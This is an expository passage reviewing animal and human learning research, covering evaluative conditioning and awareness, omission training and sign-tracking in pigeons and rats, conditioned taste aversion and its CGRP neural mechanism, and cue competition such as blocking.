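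A different problem with memory tests is that someone who can't remember what appeared with a drink may reason that it must have been something nice, since the drink seems nice. The researcher would then record a memory that doesn't exist, and might miss a case of liking without memory. In *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects*, Stahl, Bena and colleagues (2023) gave people two sets of buttons marked "pleasant" and "unpleasant". People used the upper set to report the pairing if they felt they remembered it, and otherwise used the lower set to report whether they liked the thing itself.

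If liking can outlast the feeling of remembering, answers on the lower buttons should still lean towards the original pairing. Stahl and colleagues found no support for this. An earlier method, which used one set of buttons for both kinds of answer, had found a small effect, but it could only estimate how often people relied on memory, whereas the newer test recorded this for every item. The newer test still measures what people feel they remember when they judge an item, not what they noticed during the pairings.

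Ingendahl, Woitzel and colleagues (2023), in *From Deviant Likes to Reversed Effects*, found another bias that could hide unaware conditioning. Suppose a drink is paired with a puppy, which the researcher classes as pleasant. A person with a dog phobia might come to dislike the drink and correctly remember that it appeared with something they found unpleasant. The researcher would mark that memory as wrong and the pairing as unaware, so the dislike would count as unaware conditioning in the wrong direction. Ingendahl and colleagues corrected for this bias in four experiments with 502 people in total, but still found no evidence of unaware conditioning.

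The evidence suggests that people usually have to notice a pairing, and probably remember it, before it changes what they like. This counts heavily against misattribution as the main explanation, but it supports the propositional view less strongly, because an association might also need attention to form. The experiments on causal direction are better evidence that beliefs partly cause the change in liking.

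### From ratings to behaviour

People may rate something differently without changing how they behave towards it. In *Learning to Dislike Chocolate*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017) showed 52 women a total of 100 pairings, which matched pictures of chocolate with unpleasant images and pictures of fruit with pleasant ones. Another 50 women saw both foods paired equally often with pleasant and unpleasant images. All the women then rated the pictures and took a reaction-time test. Later, they had eight minutes to taste and rate chocolate from a supply of 120 small pieces.

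| Measure | Difference between groups, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Ratings of chocolate pictures relative to fruit | 1.28 |
| Reaction-time test, chocolate relative to fruit | 0.48 |
| Rating of the chocolate they tasted | 0.41 |
| Amount of chocolate eaten | 0.16 (not statistically significant) |

The first group ate 33.6 grams on average and the second 37.7, a difference of less than one five-gram piece. The large effect in the top row partly reflects liking for fruit, since the score subtracts liking for fruit from liking for chocolate and the first group had seen fruit with pleasant images. The women also already knew what chocolate tasted like, which may have limited the effect of a few minutes of nasty pictures. The amounts eaten varied so much that the experiment could not rule out a useful reduction. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from the first group eating 14 grams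 less than the second to eating 6 grams more.

Wang and colleagues cite mixed results from other experiments. In one, pairing beer with negative words and pictures reduced drinking for up to a week. In another, people chose healthier food after seeing images of bad health, whether those images had been paired with snacks or with fruit. The images may have worked by making people think about health rather than through the pairing.

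Uram and Balas (2026) recount in *Shaping attitudes toward body-related cues via evaluative conditioning* that early experiments made women more satisfied with their bodies by pairing photographs of those bodies with smiling faces. Larger and better-controlled studies, including a trial with adolescents who had eating disorders, then found no benefit over a placebo. Replacing the smiles with social media "likes" and emojis didn't help either. In their own experiment, with 146 people, Uram and Balas instead paired neutral geometric shapes with photographs of average-weight or obese bodies. They predicted that people would come to like the shapes shown with average-weight bodies more. People's attitudes toward a meaningless shape are probably much easier to change than their long-held views of their own bodies.

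Everyday objects rarely appear with only pleasant or only unpleasant things. *Anxiety, Cognitive Biases, and Evaluative Conditioning*, a 2026 eye-tracking paper, notes that people who see something paired with both don't simply average the good and the bad. *Evaluative Conditioning* (2023), a review in the *Annual Review of Psychology*, lists the effect's relevance to everyday life among the field's most important open questions.

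### When a pairing is fair evidence

In the laboratory, acquired liking is a mistake if people treat it as a judgement of quality, because a computer chose the pairings at random. Outside the laboratory, good things often go together. Suppose half the restaurants in a town are good, and a passer-by sees smiling diners at 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. A restaurant with smiling diners then has a 67% chance of being good, so it is sensible to like it a little more. In advertisements, every restaurant has smiling diners, so the smiles leave the chance at 50%. A feature stops being a sign of quality once anyone can add it, as happened with answer length when answers were padded.

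Causal direction matters for the same reason. A smile is evidence about a food if the food caused it, but not if the person was already smiling when the food arrived. Pairings affected participants in *What Causes What* more strongly when the object caused the reaction, which suggests that people are at least partly sensitive to whether a pairing is informative.

People are less careful in other cases. Ingendahl and colleagues describe how people can come to dislike the bearer of bad news, or a social group they have seen alongside a stigmatised one. A pairing is no reason to blame a messenger who didn't cause the news, or to like a drink advertised with puppies. Noticing the pairing might allow people to discount it, but the conditioning also seems to depend on their noticing it. The other major question the 2023 review leaves open is how much control people have once they have noticed.

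## Why do animals keep responding to a cue when responding costs them the reward?

Animals sometimes respond to a cue that has been paired with food even when responding makes them lose the food. Breland and Breland (1961) described several cases in *The Misbehavior of Organisms*. The cases came from their business, which trained animals for zoos, fairs and television commercials and had by then conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species.

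For one display, the Brelands wanted a raccoon to earn food by putting coins in a metal box. The raccoon easily learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it. When the Brelands required two coins for each reward, the raccoon sometimes spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in the box. The rubbing earned nothing and got worse with time, so the Brelands gave up on the display.

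Pigs trained to put large wooden coins in a piggy bank had similar trouble. A pig would carry the coins briskly for weeks or months, then begin dropping them on the way, pushing them along the ground with its snout and tossing them in the air. Eventually the pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and didn't get enough to eat in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

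The Brelands called this instinctive drift, meaning that a learned action gradually gives way to something the species naturally does to get food. Pigs root for food, and a raccoon's rubbing may help remove a crayfish's shell. In another case, chickens only had to stand on a platform, but more than half of them scratched at it instead. The Brelands thought Skinner's accidental reinforcement might explain this, though coincidence does not easily explain why so many chickens developed the same behavior.

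These are trainers' anecdotes, without control groups, and the term "instinctive drift" describes the pattern without explaining why a raccoon would treat a coin like a crayfish. The most likely reason is that the coin had come to predict food, and later experiments with pigeons support this.

### Pecking that earns nothing

In 1968, Brown and Jenkins discovered that pigeons start to peck a key (a small disc on the wall) if it regularly lights up before free grain arrives. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, report that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, and most first did so between trials 20 and 40. The procedure is called autoshaping because the experimenter doesn't have to shape the behaviour by rewarding small steps towards it. Dayan and colleagues note that it even produces reliable pecking faster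 than a procedure that gives food only when the bird pecks.

Accidental reinforcement cannot explain the first peck, because food can strengthen pecking only after the bird has pecked. Birds did not reliably start pecking when the grain came before the light, or when the light and grain came at unrelated times. Later pecks are harder to interpret, because grain arrived soon after each one and may have kept the birds pecking.

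In 1969, Williams and Williams tested pigeons under a rule that made a peck cancel the food. A key lit up for six seconds, and grain followed only if the bird had not pecked it. A peck turned off the light and ended the trial without food. All ten birds that faced this rule from the start began to peck the key, and nine of them kept doing so, at widely varying rates. Other birds had already been getting food after their pecks. When the rule changed, they slowed down only slightly and kept pecking for more than 1,000 trials. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reports that only one pigeon collected more than 90% of the available food.

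Psychologists call this procedure omission training, or negative automaintenance. Sheffield had earlier used the same rule with dogs. One of them, Vicki, kept salivating through 800 trials even though salivating cancelled her food.

Perhaps the pigeons found it rewarding to turn off the light, since the light normally went off just as food arrived. Schwartz tested this in *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, using a key that stayed lit after a peck. The birds still pecked on 50 to 66% of trials and so lost at least half of their food.

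### How much the penalty matters

Losing food for pecking does make pigeons peck less, though. Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, gave eight birds some trials with a red key, on which a peck cancelled the food, and others with a white key, on which pecking made no difference. The experimenters gave each bird food as often on white trials as it had obtained it on red ones, so the two colours predicted food equally well. All eight pigeons pecked the white key substantially more, and they preferred the white key when both lit up together. When the experimenters swapped the colours, the birds' pecking shifted too. The birds must have learned something about what pecking did.

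Williams and Williams had seen a similar effect when they added a second key that lit up at the same time as the first. Pecking the second key did not prevent the reward, and the birds came to favour that key. When the keys switched roles without warning, the birds soon changed their preference to match.

The 2006 paper by Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen, *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective*, is much less favourable to the original claim. They gave 12 pigeons between 17 and 27 sessions of omission training, and the birds almost stopped pecking, averaging 1.3 pecks a minute. At that rate, a pigeon would peck at a six-second light about once in every eight presentations. The team estimated that the final rate was close to that of pigeons with no training to peck. Pecking nearly disappeared even in birds that had been through 168 to 237 sessions of ordinary autoshaping.

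A peck turned off the light for Williams and Williams's birds but not for Sanabria's. This difference alone probably doesn't explain the conflicting results, because Schwartz's key also stayed lit after a peck, and his birds still pecked on at least half of the trials.

The 2006 result seriously weakens the claim that pigeons can't stop pecking. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a cue for food can draw pecks that have never earned anything. Before the omission rule applied, all 12 birds had been through training in which food could follow a peck, so the experiment tested whether pecking stops and not how it starts. The ten birds that began pecking under the omission rule are still good evidence that pecking can start without reward.

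Counting pecks or lever presses can also understate an animal's attraction to a cue. In *An omission procedure reorganizes the microstructure of sign-tracking while preserving incentive salience*, Chang and Smith trained ten rats with a lever that slid into the chamber for ten seconds before a little sugar solution arrived. They then changed the rules for five of the rats, so that pressing the lever cancelled the sugar. Each of the other five received sugar on the same schedule as one of the penalised rats, regardless of its own behaviour. Presses fell by 71% in the penalised group and 22% in the other group.

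The penalised rats still approached the lever about as often as the others did. Biting fell from 77% to 17% of their recorded responses to the lever, while sniffing rose from zero to 27%. They spent only about 12% of the lever period at the food cup. Sniffing never lost them any sugar, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept sniffing if it had. But it does suggest that the lever stayed attractive after they had learned not to press it. Lesaint and colleagues describe a similar result in four squirrel monkeys, which almost entirely stopped pressing a key when pressing it cancelled their food, but still turned towards it and occasionally approached it.

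### Two routes to action

According to the leading account, a learned prediction of food directly triggers approach and feeding movements through a Pavlovian process separate from instrumental learning. This would explain why the response often resembles what the animal would do with the reward itself. In an experiment cited by Lewon and Domjan, rats licked and gnawed a lever that predicted food, but mostly sniffed and pawed one that predicted rewarding brain stimulation.

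The two routes may produce different kinds of pecks. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, found that rewarding pecks or withholding the reward changed how often pigeons made long pecks but not short ones. They proposed that the short pecks come from the pigeon's normal feeding pattern.

Approaching whatever predicts food is usually sensible because the food is usually nearby, but it fails when the way to the food leads in another direction. Dayan and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Hershberger in which chicks had to run away from food to get it, and could not learn to do so. They also describe Wolfgang Köhler's observation of dogs separated from food by a fence. Dogs that started far enough away ran around the fence, but those that started close to it ran straight towards the food and failed to reach it.

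Dayan and colleagues turned this account into a model of omission training. Their simulated pigeon keeps three running averages of reward and updates each with a prediction error, as in Rescorla and Wagner's rule. The averages track the reward it gets when the light comes on ($v$), after withholding a peck ($q_N$), and after pecking ($q_G$). If food counts as 1, $q_N$ approaches 1 and $q_G$ approaches 0 with experience, so a bird guided only by consequences would nearly always withhold.

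The model then adds a pull towards pecking that is equal to $v$. The better the light predicts food, the stronger the pull. A weight $\omega$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the pull counts compared with the consequences:

$$P(\text{withhold}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu\left[(1-\omega)(q_N - q_G) - \omega v\right]}}$$

Here $\mu$ determines how consistently the bird follows the stronger tendency, and Dayan and colleagues set it to 5. The bird gets food only when it withholds, so if its behaviour settles, $v$ comes to equal the probability of withholding. Solving the equation with this value of $v$ gives the following long-run behaviour.

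| Weight on the pull ($\omega$) | Trials on which the bird withholds and gets food |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 2/3 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |
| 1 | 24% |

At a weight of two thirds, the bird withholds on exactly half of trials, whatever the value of $\mu$, because the pull and the consequences cancel out. Even a bird that gives consequences no weight withholds on about a quarter of trials. When it pecks, it loses food, which lowers its prediction of food and weakens the pull. It then withholds more often, so food returns and strengthens the pull again.

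The weight would have to be between about 0.67 and 0.85 to match Schwartz's birds, which pecked on 50 to 66% of trials. This is a weak test, since adjusting the weight can reproduce almost any pecking rate up to 76%.

Dayan and colleagues also suggest why the Brelands' animals got worse with practice. Early in training, an animal may choose actions by considering what they will lead to, which makes it obvious that rubbing a coin loses the reward. With practice it relies more on habit, which doesn't involve looking ahead, and the pull may then control its behavior more easily. The researchers present this as a hypothesis for brain experiments to test.

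Their model has only one thing to peck, so it can't explain why pigeons moved to a harmless key. Lesaint and colleagues attach the learned value to each object instead. Their simulation has two systems. One learns what each action leads to and plans the shortest way to food. The other learns the values of objects, such as the key or the food tray, and favours acting on the most valuable one.

Simulated pigeons with a weight of 0.9 on the object system kept pecking and lost almost half of the 50 rewards available in each session. Those with a weight of 0.2 pecked a few times while exploring, then largely stopped. When Lesaint and colleagues gave the persistent peckers a second, harmless key, the birds moved to it because pecks at the harmful key lowered that key's value. They also switched when the two keys swapped roles.

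Lesaint and colleagues use the two weights to reconcile the conflicting experiments, suggesting that most of Williams and Williams's pigeons had a high weight and Sanabria's had a low one. This is possible, but it requires the two laboratories to have had rather different birds. If half of all pigeons were persistent peckers, a random group of 12 would have only about a 0.3% chance of including one or none. Rats from different suppliers do differ in this way, but Lesaint and colleagues had no such evidence for pigeons. They also chose the model's settings by hand to match the general pattern of results and left out timing, which could matter because one procedure turns the light off early and the other doesn't.

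### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

The idea that individuals differ in this weight came from work on rats. In a 2011 experiment by Flagel and colleagues, a lever appeared before food arrived, and the rats didn't have to touch it to get the food. Some rats, called sign-trackers, approached and handled the lever more and more eagerly. Others, called goal-trackers, responded to the lever by going straight to where the food would arrive. Both groups had learned that the lever predicted food.

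The type of cue also affects what an animal does. Lewon and Domjan cite an experiment in which rats approached a light that predicted food, but explored the food cup when the cue was a clicking sound. This may be because a sound gives a rat less to approach.

Sign-tracking seems to depend less than goal-tracking on how much the animal currently wants the food. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* found that making the food less desirable reduced rats' visits to the food cup (goal-tracking) but not their approach to the cue (sign-tracking). However, none of the rats was a pure sign-tracker, possibly because the reward was a sugar solution, which is harder to separate from its container than a pellet.

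People can have similar difficulties. Lesaint and colleagues cite an experiment by Guitart-Masip and colleagues in which many people struggled to learn that they had to withhold an action to get a reward. Dayan and colleagues suggest that the same tendency could lead someone to stop at a bakery on the way to work, although they don't think it explains every lapse of self-control.

A pigeon that pecks under the omission rule can still predict food correctly from the light. Suppose it pecks on half of the trials. Food then follows the half of the lights that it doesn't peck and never comes at any other time, so 0.5 is the correct value for the light. The bird's mistake is to treat a good predictor of food as something worth pecking. Improving the prediction wouldn't solve the problem, because the bird's tendency to peck grows with the amount of food the light correctly predicts.

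## Why is illness blamed on a food and not on a sound or a light?

A pigeon learning about a lit key gets its grain within seconds. An animal that eats something poisonous may not feel ill for hours, and by then it has seen and heard many other things. Rats deal with this credit-assignment problem partly by ignoring most of those things. When they feel sick, they learn to avoid the taste of what they recently ate or drank, which psychologists call conditioned taste aversion.

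John Garcia came across the effect in the 1950s while studying low doses of radiation. According to *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015), the doses did little to the rats except make them drink less, and only in the radiation chamber. The water bottles there were plastic, while those in the home cages were glass. Garcia suspected that the rats could taste the difference. When his team flavoured the chamber's water with saccharin, drinking fell by much more.

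### Two cues and two punishments

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats saccharin-flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at every lick. They then made some rats ill, with radiation or a lithium injection, and gave others a shock to the feet. After several rounds, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise.

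| Cue | After illness | After shock |
|---|---|---|
| Taste of saccharin | Strong aversion | Weak aversion or none |
| Light and noise | Weak aversion or none | Strong aversion |

If tastes were more salient than lights and noises, meaning easier to notice and learn about, both groups should have learned more about the taste. Rescorla and Wagner's rule doesn't predict the result either. In its full form, the learning rate is one number for the cue multiplied by another for the outcome. If saccharin's number is three times the light's, saccharin gains three times as much credit as the light whether illness or shock follows. The rule could reproduce the table only if the learning rate depended on the combination of cue and outcome, so that it was high for taste with illness and near zero for light with illness.

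This is selective association, in which the animal considers only some kinds of cause for a given kind of outcome. The restriction isn't absolute, since rats tested under rather different conditions have learned to avoid a taste that was followed by shock.

Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper. One reviewer complained that nobody knew how X-ray reinforcement worked, but apparently assumed that the workings of shock were understood. Garcia's team repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste, and again the rats connected taste with illness and size with shock.

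### Is the restriction really built in?

A more serious objection was that neither experiment had a control group. Shock might make a rat nervous about any light or noise for a while, and illness might make it wary of any taste, even if the rat had not learned to associate the two events. Miller and Domjan found in 1981 that both effects exist but fade quickly. Rats avoided an unfamiliar light or noise more if they were shocked immediately before the test, but not if they were shocked five minutes earlier. Lithium made them wary of saccharin 35 minutes later, but not six hours later.

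Miller and Domjan then ran an experiment whose results these effects could not explain. Each rat had a light or saccharin paired once with either shock or lithium, and the next day it received the other punishment alone. By the test four days later, every conditioned rat had therefore experienced both shock and illness. Rats almost completely avoided a light that had come before shock or a taste that had come before lithium. The other two combinations produced no sign of learning.

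Rats might also learn from experience to associate illness with taste rather than with lights or sounds, since they taste every meal before they feel it in the gut. Domjan and a colleague therefore tested pups one day after birth. Newborn rats cannot see or hear, so the experiment used the feel of a cardboard surface in place of a light. Illness made the pups avoid saccharin, and shock made them avoid cardboard. This pattern more likely has a strong genetic basis, though experience in the womb could conceivably explain it.

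The evidence is good, though there is less of it than the experiment's fame suggests. Domjan counts about three thousand reports of conditioned taste aversion but fewer than a dozen that compare both cues with both punishments, and five of those are by him and his colleagues.

### Learning across hours

In most conditioning experiments, animals learn much more slowly when the outcome comes more than a few seconds after the cue. *Ingestive Classics*, a commentary series from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, describes a 1967 experiment in which Smith and Roll gave rats saccharin and then X-rays between half an hour and 12 hours later. Rats could learn an aversion to saccharin even with the 12-hour gap. In *Learned taste aversions in rats*, Green and Rachlin made rats ill by spinning them on a turntable instead, and found aversions with delays of up to nine hours.

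The restriction may help explain how this is possible. Suppose a rat notices 300 things between drinking saccharin and feeling ill, and only two of them, including the saccharin, are tastes. If the rat could link any of them to the illness, the saccharin would have 299 competitors, nearly all of them more recent, but it has only one if the rat can link only tastes. Revusky proposed an explanation of this kind in 1977, but it can't be complete, because the newborn pups already connected taste with illness and not with shock, yet learned only when the lithium came immediately after the saccharin, not 30 minutes later. Remembering a taste for hours seems to be a separate ability that develops later.

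### Blaming the wrong food

The rats in all these experiments wrongly blamed the saccharin for their illness. An animal that considers only foods as possible causes will blame a food even when X-rays made it ill.

People also blame food for illness it didn't cause. In 1978, Ilene Bernstein gave some children an unusual ice cream called Mapletoff, flavoured with maple and black walnut, before chemotherapy that causes nausea. One comparison group played with a toy before the same treatment, and another ate the ice cream before a treatment that doesn't upset the stomach. Roitman (2022), in *Ilene Bernstein and conditioned taste aversions in humans*, recounts that weeks later both comparison groups ate Mapletoff happily, while the children who had eaten it before the nauseating drugs tended to choose a toy instead. Bernstein later offered all the groups a choice between Mapletoff and another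 unusual flavour, Hawaiian Delight. The children who had eaten Mapletoff before the nauseating drugs avoided it but ate as much ice cream in total as the others, so they had not come to dislike ice cream in general.

Cancer treatment can also put children off familiar foods, though the size of this effect is harder to judge. *The influence of pediatric cancer treatment on taste perception and food hedonics*, a systematic review, cites an experiment on familiar foods eaten four or five hours before treatment. A week later, 62.5% of the children on nauseating drugs had developed aversions, but so had 35.4% of those on other drugs. More than half of the 62.5% may therefore be unrelated to nausea.

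Beliefs about a pairing affect how much evaluative conditioning changes what people like, but they seem to protect much less against food aversions. Bernstein (1994), in *Development of food aversions during illness*, notes that people develop strong aversions even when they know that stomach flu or chemotherapy made them sick. Rats can acquire an aversion even under anaesthetic, provided they tasted the food beforehand.

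Nausea makes people dislike the taste of a food as well as avoid it. In a survey that Bernstein describes, people whose food allergies caused nausea said they disliked the taste of the food. Those whose allergies caused hives or mouth sores also avoided the food, but they still liked it and wished they could eat it.

People seem to favour foods as the cause of sickness, but they can also link it to sights and sounds. Some cancer patients begin to feel sick when they enter the clinic or see the infusion equipment, before receiving any drug. *Overshadowing as prevention of anticipatory nausea and vomiting in pediatric cancer patients* (Geiger and Wolfgram, 2013) cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies that put the average rate at 29%. These patients have usually had several treatments in the same place, so their experience differs from that of a rat that has had a cue paired with sickness only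 once.

### Giving the blame somewhere to go

When a patient is likely to blame a food for their illness, doctors can supply one that doesn't matter to their diet. In a 1987 experiment, Broberg and Bernstein gave children coconut and root beer sweets between a meal and chemotherapy. According to Geiger and Wolfgram, these children were twice as likely as others to eat some of a similar meal later. The strong flavour of the sweets presumably overshadowed the meal, so the children blamed the sweets for illness they would otherwise have blamed on the meal.

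Mattes (1994), in *Prevention of food aversions in cancer patients during treatment*, tested the same idea with 209 patients, using a fruit drink, halva or a smell as the scapegoat. Patients who came to dislike the scapegoat developed 30% fewer aversions to their normal foods than the other patients. Patients could not be randomly assigned to dislike the scapegoat, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But people who form aversions easily would probably dislike both the scapegoat and their normal foods, which would tend to hide a benefit. The drink worked best, probably because patients consumed more of it.

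### Why new flavours get the blame

Bernstein considers novelty perhaps the most important property of a food in determining whether it becomes the target of a learned aversion. This makes sense, because an animal has usually eaten a familiar food before without falling ill. Suppose one new food in ten is poisonous, and a poisonous food causes illness half the time. After four meals without illness, the chance that a food is poisonous falls from 10% to 0.7%. If the animal then falls ill after eating this food together with a new one, the new one is over ten times as likely to be the cause.

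Blaming food is a mistake when no food caused the illness. Bernstein and a colleague implanted pumps in rats that released lithium continuously for eight days. Rats on a new diet ate much less and developed an aversion to it, while rats on their usual chow were hardly affected. Rats with growing tumours also came to dislike a new diet they had been eating, and their intake nearly doubled when the experimenters offered a different food. Part of their loss of appetite was therefore a learned aversion to a food that had not made them ill. Changing the diet every three days kept their intake higher, since each food had less time to become associated with the illness.

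It is less clear whether this matters much for patients. Unlike a laboratory rat, a person who has come to dislike one food can usually eat another, though Bernstein thinks fussy eaters with a long illness may be at risk.

### What happens in the brain when the illness arrives

By the time the animal feels ill, the flavour has gone, and Rescorla and Wagner's rule gives no credit to an absent cue. *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that the illness signal reactivates the brain's response to the flavour.

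In one experiment, mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid, which was new to some of them and familiar to others that had drunk it on four earlier days. Thirty minutes later, an injection of lithium made the mice ill. Two days after that, the mice that were new to the drink strongly avoided it, while the others still preferred it to water.

The team stained the brains of some mice for a protein that marks recently active cells. A network in the amygdala, a region long associated with emotional learning, was more active after the new flavour than after the familiar one. The difference appeared while the mice drank, during the illness, and when they tasted the flavour again days later. During drinking, the lateral septum responded more to the familiar flavour. When the team artificially activated this region while mice drank something new, the mice did not learn the aversion.

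Zimmerman and colleagues implanted electrodes in the central amygdala to follow individual cells. The new flavour activated 34% of these cells, compared with 11% for water and, in a separate experiment, 17% for a familiar flavour. Nearly all of the cells activated by the new flavour became quieter once the mouse stopped drinking, so they did not bridge the half-hour gap by staying active.

Hindbrain neurons that make a peptide called CGRP carry the illness signal to the central amygdala. When the team switched these neurons on with bursts of light 30 minutes after the meal, the cells that had responded to the new flavour became active again within moments of each burst. Cells that had responded to water reacted much less. Illness from lithium also reactivated the flavour cells.

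The team then intervened in several ways:

- Activating CGRP neurons after the meal, with no lithium, produced an aversion to a new flavour but not to a familiar one.
- Silencing their connections to the central amygdala during the illness weakened the learning without abolishing it.
- Destroying the CGRP neurons impaired the learning, and lithium no longer preferentially reactivated the flavour cells.

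Two days later, the flavour cells that CGRP stimulation had activated most responded more strongly to the flavour. In mice that drank the flavour repeatedly without becoming ill, the response faded. New flavours also raised the activity of the enzyme protein kinase A for tens of seconds, while familiar ones barely raised it. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that this chemical change could mark the cells for later reactivation, which would explain why animals blame illness on new flavours.

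These experiments are strong evidence that CGRP neurons carry much of the illness signal. They are less conclusive about whether the reactivation itself causes the learning, because nobody blocked the reactivation while leaving the illness signal intact. It is also unknown how well the signal distinguishes between two new flavours when an animal has recently eaten both.

### CGRP neurons respond to drinking too

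Later in 2025, Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues reported in *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* that some CGRP neurons are already active during a meal. They recorded single cells while hungry mice drank Ensure, a liquid food. About 23% of the cells became active within seconds of the first lick. These cells responded to sugar, fat, salty water and a calorie-free sweetener, but very few responded when mice licked an empty bottle. Lithium activated 43% of the cells, and only 4% responded to both food and lithium.

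The team then silenced CGRP neurons while mice drank a new sweet solution, but not during the illness that followed. The mice didn't develop the aversion. They had drunk as much of the solution as other mice on the first day, so the silencing had not spoiled the taste. CGRP neurons therefore seem to help the brain register the flavour as well as the illness.

This complicates Zimmerman and colleagues' result with light, which would have activated both kinds of CGRP neuron. Activating the kind that normally responds to drinking might by itself revive the response to a flavour. That explanation doesn't work well for lithium, which also reactivated the flavour cells, because Jarvie and colleagues found that lithium mostly acts on the other kind.

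### Learning to like what nourishes

Delayed effects can also make a flavour more attractive. Rats short of thiamine (vitamin B1) come to drink more of a flavour when they receive thiamine after it. Calories can have a similar effect. In the usual experiment, a rat drinks one flavour while a tube delivers dissolved sugar or starch to its stomach, and another flavour while the tube delivers water. Given a later choice, it generally prefers the flavour that came with calories. This is as much a mistake as the aversion to saccharin, because the calories came from the tube and not from the flavoured drink.

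However, more calories do not always make a flavour more attractive. Jarvie and colleagues twice gave mice a new flavour of sweetened water and then infused a millilitre of liquid into their stomachs. Mice that received salt water later chose the flavour over plain water 86% of the time. Mice that received concentrated fat, containing about two kilocalories, chose it only 51% of the time. The fat activated more CGRP neurons than Ensure did, so it probably made the mice uncomfortable. Infusing Ensure did not reduce the preference, but because the salt-water group was already at 86%, the test left little room to detect an increase.

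Experiments with people have given mixed results, and the preference is much less reliable than in rats. Most adults have already tasted most flavours many times, so they may learn little from a few high-calorie drinks in a laboratory.

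## What stops animals from crediting every cue that precedes a reward?

When rats become ill, they mostly consider tastes as possible causes. This doesn't help them with a shock, which might be connected with any of the sights and sounds around them. To learn which of these matter, an animal has to compare what happens with and without each cue.

*Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS in Fear Conditioning* (Rescorla, 1968) showed that whether rats come to fear a tone depends on how often they get shocks without it, as well as during it. Frightened rats press a lever for food less often, so Rescorla measured fear of the tone by how much pressing dropped while it played. In the first experiment, every rat had the same chance of getting a shock during the tone. Rats that got shocks only during the tone came to fear it, but rats that were just as likely to get a shock without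 the tone did not. The number of times the tone was paired with a shock can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both groups.

The second experiment varied the probability of a shock during the tone and without it. Rats feared the tone more when shocks were more likely during it, and less when shocks were more likely without it. Course slides from Florida State University show a comparison of four groups. The chance of a shock during the tone was 40% for every group, and the chance without it was 0, 10, 20 or 40%, depending on the group.

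Rescorla and Wagner's rule has no term for contingency, but it reproduces these results if the experimental chamber counts as a cue that is always present. When the tone is off, only the chamber can predict the shock, so its weight settles at the chance of a shock without the tone. When the tone is on, the two weights must add up to 0.4.

| Chance of shock without the tone | Final weight of the chamber | Final weight of the tone |
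|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0 |

The tone's final weight equals the difference between the two probabilities, which is the usual measure of contingency. But the rule predicts that even a useless tone gets some credit at first. Suppose the chance of a shock is always 40%, periods with and without the tone alternate, and the learning rate is 0.2. On average, the tone's weight rises to about 0.13 over the first four tones, then falls back towards zero as credit shifts to the chamber.

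A cue can also lose credit to a better predictor. Wagner and colleagues showed this in 1968 by presenting a light with one of two tones. For some animals, the outcome always followed the light with the first tone and never followed the light with the second. For others, it followed each combination half the time. The outcome therefore followed the light half the time for every animal, but animals responded to the light much less when the tones predicted the outcome. Psychologists call this the relative validity effect.

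The simplest version of Rescorla and Wagner's rule does not predict this. If all the weights start at zero and change at the same rate, the light's weight ends at 0.33 in both groups. The full rule lets the weights change faster when the outcome occurs than when it doesn't. If they change twice as fast, the light's weight ends at 0.44 when the tones are uninformative and 0.33 when they are informative, so the difference is at least in the right direction.

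### Blocking and the failures to find it

Leon Kamin's blocking experiment, published in 1969, is the best-known evidence that cues compete. Kamin first taught rats that a noise came before a shock, then added a light to the noise and continued the shocks. When he presented the light alone, these rats showed little fear of it. Rats that had skipped the first stage feared it strongly, although they had experienced the light with the shock just as many times.

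The rule explains this. With a learning rate of 0.2, ten pairings bring the noise's weight to 0.89, leaving little prediction error when the light is added. Ten more pairings with both cues raise the light's weight to only 0.05, compared with 0.50 for a rat that skipped the first stage. Kamin's own explanation was similar, that a rat learns nothing from a shock it fully expects. Pearce and Hall (1980) describe another group of theories, in which the cue becomes ineffective rather than the shock.

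*The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, a 2016 paper by Maes, Boddez and colleagues, reported 15 failures to find blocking. This surprised many psychologists because blocking had become a standard test for theories of learning. The team had only wanted a dependable procedure for studying blocking in rodents, and Tom Beckers, who supervised the work, had found the effect in earlier experiments. They tried mice and several strains of rats. Their control animals also had a first stage, but with a different cue, which is a fairer comparison than Kamin's because both groups get the same number of shocks. The few hints of blocking disappeared in follow-up experiments. The last experiment exactly repeated a published procedure, with enough animals that it would probably have detected blocking, and still found none.

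Soto, in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, replied that most of the failures were unsurprising. Ten of the experiments combined cues from the same sense, such as two sounds. An animal may treat two similar sounds as a single new one. It then applies less of what it knows about the first sound, so the shock surprises it again and the second sound gains credit. In three other experiments, even the control animals hardly feared the added cue, which left little fear to block. Soto attributes the results of the remaining two experiments, both with mice, to chance or to mice noticing tones more than lights.

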